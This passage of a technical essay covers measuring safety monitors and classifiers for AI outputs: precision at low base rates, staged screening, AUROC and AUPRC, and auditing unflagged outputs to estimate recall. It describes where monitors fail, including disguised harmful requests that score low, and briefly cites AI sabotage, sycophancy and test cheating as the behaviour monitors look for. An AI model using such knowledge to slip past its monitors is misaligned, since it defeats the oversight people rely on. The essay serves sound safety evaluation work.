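Bielik Guard, HerBERT-PL-Guard and Qwen3Guard each made about 65 correct flags, so their precision differs only because they made different numbers of false flags. The correct flags may be on different prompts, because the annotators judged each classifier by its own definition of unsafe content. We also don't know how many harmful prompts each classifier missed, because nobody read the prompts that none of them flagged.

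These results reverse the ranking on PolyGuard-PL, the translated test set in which 43.7% of the prompts are harmful. On that set, HerBERT-PL-Guard and Qwen3Guard had much higher F1 scores than Bielik Guard. Górski and colleagues, who ran the comparison, attribute the reversal to the base rate. A classifier that flags many prompts does well when nearly half of them are harmful, but its precision falls sharply when only a few percent are.

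This can't be the whole explanation. A change in base rate multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so it lowers every classifier's precision but never changes their order. To see how much the base rate explains, we can work out recall and precision on PolyGuard-PL from the F1 scores and false positive rates that Górski and colleagues report, and then apply the formula with a base rate of 3%, a plausible guess for the real prompts:

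| Classifier | Precision on PolyGuard-PL | Predicted at 3% | Measured on real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 89% | 25% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 86% | 20% | 11.4% |
| Bielik Guard | 61% | 6% | 77.7% |

The base rate accounts for most of the fall in precision for HerBERT-PL-Guard and Qwen3Guard. Bielik Guard's precision rose instead, because it wrongly flagged 19.7% of the harmless prompts in PolyGuard-PL but well under 1% of the real ones. Part of the reason is that Górski and colleagues had reset its flagging thresholds, while Wróbel and colleagues used the default. Bielik Guard's developers also trained it partly on prompts from Polish users, which may differ from PolyGuard-PL's translated ones. So both the base rate and the harmless cases in an enriched test set can make its precision figure misleading, and the formula corrects only for the base rate.

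Two versions of Bielik Guard allow a cleaner comparison because, according to Wróbel and colleagues, they differ only in a correction to the crime threshold. On Gadzi Język, where 97% of the prompts concern crime, the correction looks like a mistake because it lowered recall from 70% to 56% and F1 from 0.82 to 0.71. On the real prompts, it removed 17 of 36 false flags and eight of 74 correct ones, which raised precision from 67% to 78%. Whether the correction is worthwhile there depends on how bad it is to miss those eight harmful prompts, which precision doesn't measure.

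### How low can precision be?

A monitor with low precision can still be worth using. If a right flag brings a benefit *b* and a false flag causes a loss *c*, flagging is worthwhile whenever precision exceeds c / (b + c). Blocking flagged outputs at a precision of 0.8% would stop 117 harmless outputs for each harmful one, which few companies would accept. The same monitor would be useful to a team that reads outputs in search of harm, because they would find one harmful output per 118 flagged outputs they read, instead of one per 2,000 without the monitor.

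*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) calculates the break-even point for monitors that look for mistakes in a model's reasoning and make the model think again when they raise a flag. More than 70% of such a monitor's flags could be wrong, and it would still improve the model's answers overall. If a flag only triggers a check by a better classifier, an even lower precision may be acceptable.

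### Screening in stages

The main answer to false positives is that nobody has to act on the first flag. A monitor that uses little compute can read everything and escalate suspicious cases to a better one that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a trial of this approach on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, run alongside normal service. The first stage, a linear probe, escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

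Escalation helps because it raises the base rate that the second stage faces. The paper reports neither the base rate nor the probe's recall on this traffic, so suppose that 0.05% of exchanges are harmful and that the first stage escalates 95% of them. Suppose also that the second stage has the error rates of the StepShield judge. Then a million exchanges go through as follows:

| | Exchanges | Harmful | Share harmful |
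|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |
| Escalated by the first stage | 55,000 | 475 | 0.86% |
| Flagged by the second stage | 3,507 | 453 | 12.9% |

The base rate for the second stage is the precision of the first, which is 17 times the original base rate. The judge would have a precision of 0.8% on its own, but it reaches 12.9% as the second stage. For half of its flags to be right, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.8% as the second stage, which is far more realistic than the 0.048% it would need on its own. However, a first stage that escalates 5.5% of traffic can multiply the base rate by at most 18, and an earlier version of the system, which escalated about 10%, could multiply it by at most 10.

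Using two stages also lowers recall. The second stage can't catch a harmful exchange that the first has missed, so in this example the system catches 453 of the 500, or 91%, although each stage alone catches about 95%. This is a reason to set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms from that stage.

The example also assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. Harmless exchanges that the first stage wrongly flags are probably harder than average for the second stage too, which would put precision below 12.9%. Using two different kinds of monitor helps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. But the exchanges came from people trying to get past the safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic.

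Staging can even make a monitor less accurate. Felicia and colleagues tested a combination in which the pattern guard read each step first and passed only the uncertain ones to the judge. The guard decided 74% of the steps by itself, which saved money, but it could raise flags as well as clear steps, so the judge never saw the false alarms it raised by itself. The combination had a recall of 75.9% and a false positive rate of 44.4%, much worse than the judge alone. At a base rate of 8.1%, only 13% of its flags would be right. By contrast, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* can't refuse anything by itself, so the system can still discard the probe's false alarms.

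Human reviewers can also be a poor second stage. Given the error rates of human auditors in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), only 1.6% of their flags would be right at a base rate of 1%, which is close to the second stage's base rate in the example.

### Why a flag rate is not a precision

It is tempting to read the production figure of 0.05% as a sign that the system's flags are nearly always right. But a flag rate includes the false flags, and a simple identity links it to precision:

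flag rate × precision = base rate × recall

Both sides are the share of all traffic that is harmful and flagged. Precision can therefore be no higher than the base rate divided by the flag rate. The system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the paper gives no base rate for that. With 500 flags per million exchanges, the limits are:

| Harmful exchanges per million | Highest possible precision |
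|---|---|
| 500 or more | 100% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.2% |

These are only upper limits. Even if 500 exchanges per million were harmful, the system could in principle flag 500 harmless ones instead and have a precision of zero.

The flag rate is low enough that false alarms must be rare. Even if every flag were wrong, the false positive rate would be only about 0.05%, less than a hundredth of the StepShield judge's. Users with harmless requests would seldom notice the system, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to deploy it. But a low flag rate can also come from missing more harm. The earlier two-stage version refused only 0.036% of production traffic, and nobody could tell from that figure alone whether it made fewer false alarms or caught fewer harmful exchanges.

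To find the precision, someone has to read the flagged exchanges, or a random sample of them. At 500 flags per million, this takes a modest amount of work, and Wróbel and colleagues reviewed every prompt their classifiers flagged.

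## Which summary numbers remain informative when harm is rare?

Developers can measure a monitor's precision on one stream of traffic by reading the outputs it flags, but they also have to choose between monitors before they deploy any. To compare them, they usually want a single number that covers both misses and false alarms. Different numbers of this kind can rank the same two monitors in opposite orders.

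Take two invented monitors, Narrow and Broad. Each scores every output as high, medium or low, and flags only the high scores:

| Score | Narrow: harmful outputs | Narrow: harmless outputs | Broad: harmful outputs | Broad: harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 60% | 0.1% | 90% | 5% |
| Medium | 20% | 19.9% | 8% | 15% |
| Low | 20% | 80% | 2% | 80% |

In a million outputs with a base rate of 0.1%, Narrow catches 600 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and raises 999 false flags. Broad catches 900 and raises 49,950 false flags. Broad therefore raises 163 more false flags for each extra harmful output it catches. It is the better choice only if a miss is more than 163 times as bad as a false flag. At a base rate of 50%, Broad would catch six more harmful outputs for each extra false flag.

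The usual measures score the two as follows:

| Measure | Narrow at 50% | Broad at 50% | Narrow at 0.1% | Broad at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.016 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 65% | 90% | 65% | 90% |
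| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 60% | 1.8% | 60% | 1.8% |

At a base rate of 50%, every measure except the last ranks Broad first. At 0.1%, the Matthews coefficient and the precision-recall area rank Narrow first instead, while the other four don't change.

### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless outputs that the monitor leaves alone:

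balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for both "never flag" and "always flag" at any base rate, so neither looks good. But its formula doesn't include the base rate, and *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) points out that it doesn't reveal poor precision on imbalanced data. As harm becomes rarer, Broad's balanced accuracy stays at 0.93 while its precision falls from 95% to 1.8%.

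Averaging the two rates also makes a strong assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false flag. With 999 harmless outputs for each harmful one, a single miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 999 false flags do, which is why Broad scores higher. Someone who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false flag should prefer Narrow.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between a monitor's flags and the true labels:

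MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect monitor scores 1 and a monitor that flags at random scores about 0. The formula gives 0/0 for a monitor that never flags or always flags, which people usually count as 0. The formula includes true negatives, but they hardly affect the score when harm is rare. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) proves that the MCC tends to √(precision × recall) as the number of true negatives grows without limit. The two are already close at a base rate of 0.1%, where Broad has a geometric mean of 0.126 and an MCC of 0.122.

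When harm is rare, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) behaves much like F1, which also averages precision and recall. It drops when most flags are false, but it doesn't show whether precision or recall is low. A monitor with 90% precision and 10% recall scores about 0.3, and so does one with 10% precision and 90% recall, though few people would use them for the same job. The MCC also depends on the test set. Narrow's MCC falls from 0.65 to 0.47 when the test set changes, even though the monitor stays the same.

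### The areas under two curves

Balanced accuracy and the MCC measure a monitor's performance at one threshold, but developers can usually move the threshold to flag more or fewer outputs. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random harmful output gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

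A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall instead. A common estimate of the area under it (AUPRC) goes through the thresholds from the highest to the lowest and adds up

(increase in recall) × (precision at that threshold)

Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the base rate.

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a detector can have a high AUROC and very low precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors of AI agents that an attacker controls by planting instructions in something the agent reads. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. Only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct if 2% of sessions were attacks, and only 0.4% would be correct if 0.1% of sessions were attacks.

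AUPRC reflects the base rate of the test set. Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases in eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. Random scores would get an AUPRC of about 0.16 at the low end and 0.86 at the high end, so AUPRCs from different test sets aren't comparable. To correct for this, Abbasi and colleagues calculate the precision at each threshold for a chosen base rate, such as 2%, and take the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. The table for Narrow and Broad uses the same method.

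### Is the precision-recall area better for rare harm?

Many researchers believe AUPRC is the right choice whenever positives are rare. They often rely on arguments like those in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), a study of classifiers in biology.

Its first argument is that ROC plots don't show how class imbalance affects precision, the share of flags that are correct. In a simulation with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, one classifier found 500 of the positives and produced 160 false positives, for a precision of about 75%. With 10,000 negatives, the same threshold produced 1,600 false positives, and precision fell to about 25%. The ROC curve was the same in both cases, so a viewer can easily fall into the base-rate fallacy. The precision-recall plot shows the drop directly.

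The second argument is that AUROC can miss a difference at the top of the ranking, which matters most to someone who can check only a few cases. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8. One put many positives at the very top, and the other put most positives fairly high but mixed them with negatives. AUPRC favoured the first, with balanced and imbalanced data alike. The last two rows here follow from the score distributions in the paper:

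| | Many positives at the very top | Positives fairly high, mixed with negatives |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 32% | 4% |
| False positive rate at 95% recall | 81% | 53% |

AUROC and AUPRC also ranked programs differently on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier compared five programs that search for a certain kind of gene, on a set in which 0.8% of the candidates were genuine. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and the best AUPRC, 0.106. It was the only program that reached a tolerable precision, with about a quarter of its flags correct when it found a quarter of the genes.

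McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general preference for AUPRC. They start by writing both areas in the same form, as averages over the scores *t* of the positive cases:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

FPR(t) and flag rate(t) are the rates at threshold *t*. The second formula follows from Bayes' rule, by which the share of flags that are wrong is (1 − π) × FPR / flag rate. Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, the two formulas differ only in the division by the flag rate. The flag rate is small at high thresholds, so AUPRC gives far more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking.

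McDermott and colleagues prove that swapping a harmful output with the harmless one ranked just above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more the higher up the swap is. Suppose a monitor ranks 100 outputs, and the only two harmful ones come 2nd and 50th, each just below a harmless one. Its AUROC is 0.750 and its AUPRC is 0.27. Either swap raises AUROC to 0.755. The swap at the top raises AUPRC to 0.52, while the one in the middle raises it by less than 0.001.

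They conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on how people will use the scores, and that imbalance alone is not a reason to prefer either. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are a serious problem and only the top-scoring cases will get attention, as when a laboratory picks molecules for expensive tests. They recommend AUROC when misses are a serious problem, as in early cancer screening, because the threshold will be low and the important mistakes will be among lower-scoring cases. They also recommend AUROC when nobody knows yet how people will use the classifier.

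Their other objection is that selecting for AUPRC can be unfair to groups in which positives are rare. If positives are much rarer in one group than in another, and the scores in the rarer group are well calibrated, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly lie within the group with more positives. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting for AUPRC improved the ranking in the first group and worsened it in the second, while selecting for AUROC improved it in both. On four real datasets the effect was mild and appeared mainly where the groups' base rates differed most. Similarly, a developer who selects for overall AUPRC when building a monitor for several topics may improve it on topics where harm is common but not on those where harm is rarest.

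McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is preferable for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for this, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Saito and Rehmsmeier mostly defend the precision-recall plot for seeing how a finished classifier will perform, whereas McDermott and colleagues criticize the area under the precision-recall curve as a rule for choosing between classifiers. The table of simulated classifiers supports both positions, because the first classifier is much better for someone who can accept 1% false positives, and the second for someone who must find 95% of the cases.

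For rare harm, though, AUROC is a poor guide even when misses are very harmful. Nine-tenths of the horizontal axis of an ROC curve lies above a false positive rate of 10%. At a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor with that false positive rate raises about 100 false flags for every harmful output. AUROC is therefore mostly an average over thresholds that few developers would use, even in the first stage of a system. AUPRC has the right emphasis if it is computed at a realistic base rate, but it still averages over thresholds, and a developer will deploy only one.

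### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

The alternative is to choose a tolerable false positive rate, set the threshold to meet it, and report the recall. This is one point on the ROC curve, and it can look much worse than the area under the curve. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that reads the internal activations of AI agents had an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset but caught only 64% of the cases with a threshold meant to keep false positives within 5%. On another dataset, its AUROC was lower (0.935) but its recall was higher (72%).

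The ranking can depend on which false positive rate the evaluator chooses. Broad beats Narrow at 5% but loses badly at 0.1%, because Broad can reach 0.1% only by flagging a random fiftieth of the outputs it scores high. The base rate should guide the choice, because most flags are false when the false positive rate is far above the base rate.

Measuring a low false positive rate requires many harmless test cases. *MechAudit-40* (2026), a plan for testing detectors of attacks on language models, allows evaluators to report recall at a 0.1% false positive rate only if they have enough harmless cases to measure that rate. It also requires them to set the threshold on separate data and then keep it fixed.

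The harmless cases must also resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set detector thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. When they ran the detectors on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, wrongly flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless prompts, depending on which language model it was protecting. A threshold that looks strict doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate either. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, two detectors whose thresholds seemed equally strict had false positive rates of 36% and 0.27%.

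*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses logAUC, a metric it takes from Anthropic, as a compromise between one point on the ROC curve and the whole curve. LogAUC is the area under the curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The paper uses it for very strong classifiers, partly because it is less noisy. Narrow would score 0.62 and Broad 0.33.

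### Fixing the flag rate

Anthropic instead compares its own classifiers at a fixed flag rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it sets each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It then counts how many harmful exchanges get through, using about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers tried to get help with weapons. The best linear probe let about 1.4% through.

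This method doesn't require anyone to label WildChat. It also avoids a trade-off between precision and recall when comparing classifiers. Because flag rate × precision = base rate × recall, if two classifiers have the same flag rate on the same traffic, the one with higher precision also has higher recall. Requests for help with such weapons are presumably very rare in WildChat, so the 0.1% flag rate is close to the false positive rate.

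But the flag rates are equal only on WildChat. Anthropic's older system and a newer one that reads whole exchanges both had thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. In production, they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of traffic, respectively. This difference doesn't undermine the comparison here, because the newer system was also harder to break. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one.

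Classifiers with the same flag rate can also raise false alarms for different users. The linear probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although all of them flagged the same share of WildChat. A chemist might notice a difference that an average user would not.

### Weighting the errors

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, puts the trade-off into a formula. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, looked for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error, and they rank the finished classifiers by the same measure:

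weighted error = (50 × false alarms on ordinary traffic + 2 × false alarms on benign security questions + 5 × misses) / 57

Each term is an error rate, averaged over the test sets of that kind. Kramár and colleagues say they chose the weights because they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts but can accept an occasional false alarm on a security question.

At first sight the weights seem to make a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss. But they apply to rates, and the two rates refer to very different numbers of prompts. The expected cost per prompt is

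π × (cost of a miss) × (miss rate) + (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) × (false positive rate)

For the weights to match this, the second product of base rate and cost must be ten times the first, so

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − π) / (10π)

If one prompt in 2,000 is an attack, the weights imply that a miss is about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 100,000 is an attack, they imply that it is about 10,000 times as bad. Readers therefore need the base rate to tell how bad the weights assume a miss is relative to a false alarm. If all false alarms are equally bad, the weight of 2 implies that security questions make up about 4% of harmless traffic (2 out of 52).

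An appendix shows how much depends on the weights. Kramár and colleagues had first given misses a weight of 1, found that the probes missed far too many attacks, and raised it to 5. So the final weights came at least partly from looking at results. The table compares three of the 15 classifiers that appear in both rankings. One is a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other two are probes:

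| Classifier | Rank, misses weighted 5 | Misses | False alarms, ordinary traffic | Rank, misses weighted 1 | Misses | False alarms, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 11.5% | 0.5% | 8 | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 5 | 16.5% | 1.0% | 2 | 28.7% | 0.3% |
| Plain attention probe | 8 | 35.9% | 0.15% | 3 | 44.2% | 0.04% |

When misses counted for less, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from first to eighth place, although its answers were the same. Almost half of its weighted error then came from false alarms on security questions, 17% of which it flagged. The probes moved up partly because the new weights raised their thresholds. The plain attention probe came third although it missed 44% of attacks on average and 92% of those in very long prompts.

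Kramár and colleagues also tried strict limits on the false positive rate, but found the results confusing because a tiny change could push a classifier over the limit. A weighted error avoids such jumps, but it can let a very small improvement on ordinary traffic offset a serious weakness, such as missing nearly all attacks of one kind.

### Reporting two rates

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the miss rate (1 − recall) and the false alarm rate (the false positive rate) separately for each of the 22 language models that judged its answers. The benchmark has 1,505 pairs of answers to the same task, one acceptable and one with some misbehaviour, such as insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion, or cheating on a test.

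Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Yang and colleagues identify the models that no other model beats on both rates, including GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, rather than naming a single winner. Narrow and Broad would both be on such a list because each is better on one rate. To choose between them, a developer needs a base rate and a view of how bad each error is, both of which can differ between users of the benchmark.

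Separate rates also help readers spot changes that might look like progress in a single number. Yang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on examples of giving in to users. Afterwards it missed little misbehaviour in almost every category, but it wrongly flagged 64% to 93% of the acceptable answers. When they trained it on insecure code instead, its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but its miss rate on cheating in programming tasks rose to 86%.

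Even with the good result on insecure code, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right at a base rate of 0.05%.

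## How can recall be measured when almost every output is harmless?

The recall figures so far come from test sets in which people had labelled every case. This is normal in NER, where annotators label a whole corpus, so comparing a tagger's output with their labels shows each name it missed. A monitor's misses are much harder to find because they are among the many outputs that it didn't flag and nobody has read.

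### What flagged outputs can't show

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of a million outputs, and reviewers find that 400 of the flagged outputs are harmful. The monitor's precision is 40%. Its recall is 400 divided by the number of harmful outputs in the whole million, which reviewers can't determine by reading only the flagged ones. Recall is 100% if the other 999,000 outputs are all harmless, but only 10% if 3,600 of them are harmful.

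The same gap affects anyone who uses flags to estimate how common a harm is, because the base rate equals flag rate × precision / recall.

Lambros and Wilson (2026) faced this problem in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which compares a security community's ranking of AI risks with public incident reports. They used three language models to sort 6,639 reports into 20 kinds of risk, then corrected the counts for the models' precision and recall. For 16 of the 20 kinds, they had no direct measurement of recall on news stories about harm, one type of report, so they assumed it was about 1%. Partly for this reason, the plausible ranks of some risks span ten or more places.

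Checking a monitor against cases found independently gives a partial measure of recall. OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. But employees and monitors are both probably better at catching blatant cases than subtle ones, so recall on reported cases is likely to be higher than recall on all cases.

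### Auditing the outputs that nobody flagged

The direct solution is to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the 999,000 and find nothing harmful. Some of the other 989,000 could still be harmful. If a share *p* of the unflagged outputs is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no harmful outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So when a sample of *n* contains no harmful outputs, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

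The reviewers found no harmful outputs among the 10,000 they read, so the limit here is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which is about 300 of the 999,000 outputs. The monitor caught 400 harmful outputs and missed between 0 and about 300, so **its recall is between 57% and 100%**.

If reviewers found one harmful output in the sample, it would represent about 100 misses, and the estimate of recall would be 80%. The upper limit on misses would rise to about 470, so recall could be as low as 46%. To show that recall is at least 90%, reviewers would have to read about 67,000 unflagged outputs without finding a harmful one.

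Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) studied this problem for social media in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and they argue that this should mean precision and recall. To test ways of estimating recall, they used a simple filter that removes any comment containing one of ten keywords. On about 1.7 million comments from news sites, the filter caught 33% of the toxic ones.

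They also calculated how many randomly chosen cases reviewers must label to estimate a rare share within a given margin, with 95% confidence. The last row extends their formula to a lower share:

| Harmful share of the unflagged outputs | Labels for a margin of ±20% | Labels for a margin of ±10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 |
| 0.01% | about 960,000 | about 3.8 million |

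The margins are relative, so ±20% around 0.1% means between 0.08% and 0.12%. In the example, a share of 0.01% is 100 misses. To estimate the misses within 20%, reviewers would have to read about half of the 999,000 unflagged outputs, even after adjusting for their finite number.

### Sampling where misses are likely

If a monitor's scores are informative, the harmful outputs it misses will tend to score just below the threshold, so it makes sense to audit that region more heavily. To correct for this uneven sampling, each harmful output in the sample must count for one divided by its chance of selection. For example, a harmful output counts as four if reviewers read one in four outputs from its group, and as 200 if they read one in 200.

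Suppose 19,000 of the unflagged outputs score just below the threshold and 980,000 score far below it. Reviewers read 5,000 from each group. They find 25 harmful outputs in the first sample, which gives an estimated 95 misses in the whole first group, with a 95% interval of about 63 to 127. If the second group contains no misses, recall is between 76% and 86%. That range is much narrower than 57% to 100%, for the same amount of reading.

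But the second group may well contain harmful outputs. Reviewers found none in a sample of 5,000, but by the rule of three, up to 588 of the group's 980,000 outputs could still be harmful. Recall could then be as low as 37%. Sampling more heavily near the threshold means reviewers read fewer of the other outputs, so the narrow range depends on trusting the low scores.

The table gives the typical error (the standard error) in the estimated number of misses when there are really 100 of them:

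| | 95 of the 100 misses score near the threshold | 95 of the 100 misses score far below it |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 10,000 | 99 | 99 |
| 5,000 from each group | 35 | 136 |

When the misses score low, the weighted audit is worse than a plain random one. Its estimate is still right on average, but only because the audits that find one of the 95 distant misses count it as 196. About six in ten audits find none, so reviewers see only the few misses near the threshold and estimate recall at about 99% when it is really 80%. This is a realistic danger for harmful text because people who disguise a harmful request are trying to get a low score.

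Platforms already use weighted samples at scale. Facebook (2019) measures how common harmful content is by labelling a sample of what people saw. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily version at Pinterest, where a language model does most of the labelling. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

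views × (risk score^γ + ε)

The exponent γ controls how strongly sampling is weighted towards risky items. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection, which is essential because reweighting cannot correct for items that could never be sampled. At Pinterest, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

Dobi and colleagues tested different values of the exponent γ in a simulation where 0.5% of the items were violations and the sample had 10,000 items. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower. At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was almost three times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scoring items had such large weights that they dominated the estimate. When they made the risk scores less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average but the interval widened by up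 to 63%.

Stratified sampling is a more cautious method. The evaluator divides the outputs into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band, and weights each result by the size of its band. Wei and colleagues found that this could reduce the number of labels needed by up to half for news comments and by 15% to 42% for six Reddit forums. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a language model that classifies notes from interviews with firms. In a simulation in that paper, sampling 60 cases from each of ten bands cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

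Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods by favouring suspicious cases within each band to estimate how often a classifier is wrong. On handwritten digits, where the error rate was 1%, the estimate from 100 cases chosen this way had about a ninth of the squared error of an estimate from a random sample. On a breast cancer dataset, favouring suspicious cases without bands did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding bands made it do better. They also prove that the combination is not guaranteed to help when the scores predict the errors poorly.

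To address this, an auditor can use scores from a different model. For example, Wei and colleagues trained a separate classifier to sort the comments that their keyword filter had let through. A second model will also miss some harmful outputs, but it may give high scores to some that the monitor scored low.

### When reviewers make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they wrongly label 1% of harmless outputs as harmful. At a base rate of 0.05%, a million outputs contain 500 harmful ones and 999,500 harmless ones, and the reviewers would label 9,995 of the harmless ones as harmful. Even if they caught all 500 harmful outputs, they would produce about twenty false positives for every true positive.

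Even if all 10,000 outputs in the random sample were harmless, the reviewers would call about 100 of them harmful. Scaled up, those errors would count as about 10,000 misses, and the estimate of recall would fall to 4% even though the monitor may have missed nothing. The estimate of precision would barely change, because the same reviewers would misjudge only about six of the 600 harmless outputs that the monitor flagged.

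An error rate of 1% is not pessimistic, at least for difficult material. Dobi and colleagues compared labellers on two sets of content that experts had labelled. On one, the majority vote of three language models had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. Reviewers presumably make fewer mistakes on ordinary traffic, most of which is obviously harmless. But if their false positive rate is as high as the base rate, about half of the cases they call harmful are actually harmless, as with a monitor's flags. Misses affect the estimated total much less, because reviewers who find 90% of the harmful cases make it only 10% too low.

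The simplest remedy is to have a second reviewer reread everything the first called harmful. In the audit, this means rereading about 100 outputs instead of 10,000. The second reading has to be careful because each false positive that survives it counts as 100 misses. Pinterest does something similar when its measurements suddenly rise. It relabels the same items and has experts check those with the most influence on the estimate before accepting that the rise is real.

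### Correcting for label error

If the reviewers' error rates are known, an evaluator can also correct the total. Let *r* be the reviewers' recall and *f* their false positive rate. The share of outputs that they call harmful is

observed share = π × r + (1 − π) × f

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

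π = (observed share − f) / (r − f)

In an audit of unflagged outputs, π is the harmful share of those outputs. The correction works equally well for people and language models, and several recent papers apply it to "LLM judges", language models that grade other models' answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate *r* and *f* from a calibration set, a smaller set of cases labelled by both people and the judge. Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty from both this set and the main sample.

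For rare harm, the correction breaks down mainly because *f* is hard to measure precisely enough. Take a base rate of 0.05% and reviewers with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. They call 1.047% of outputs harmful. The corrected base rate depends on what the evaluator believes about *f*:

| Estimate of f | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.16% |
| 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 1.1% | −0.06% |

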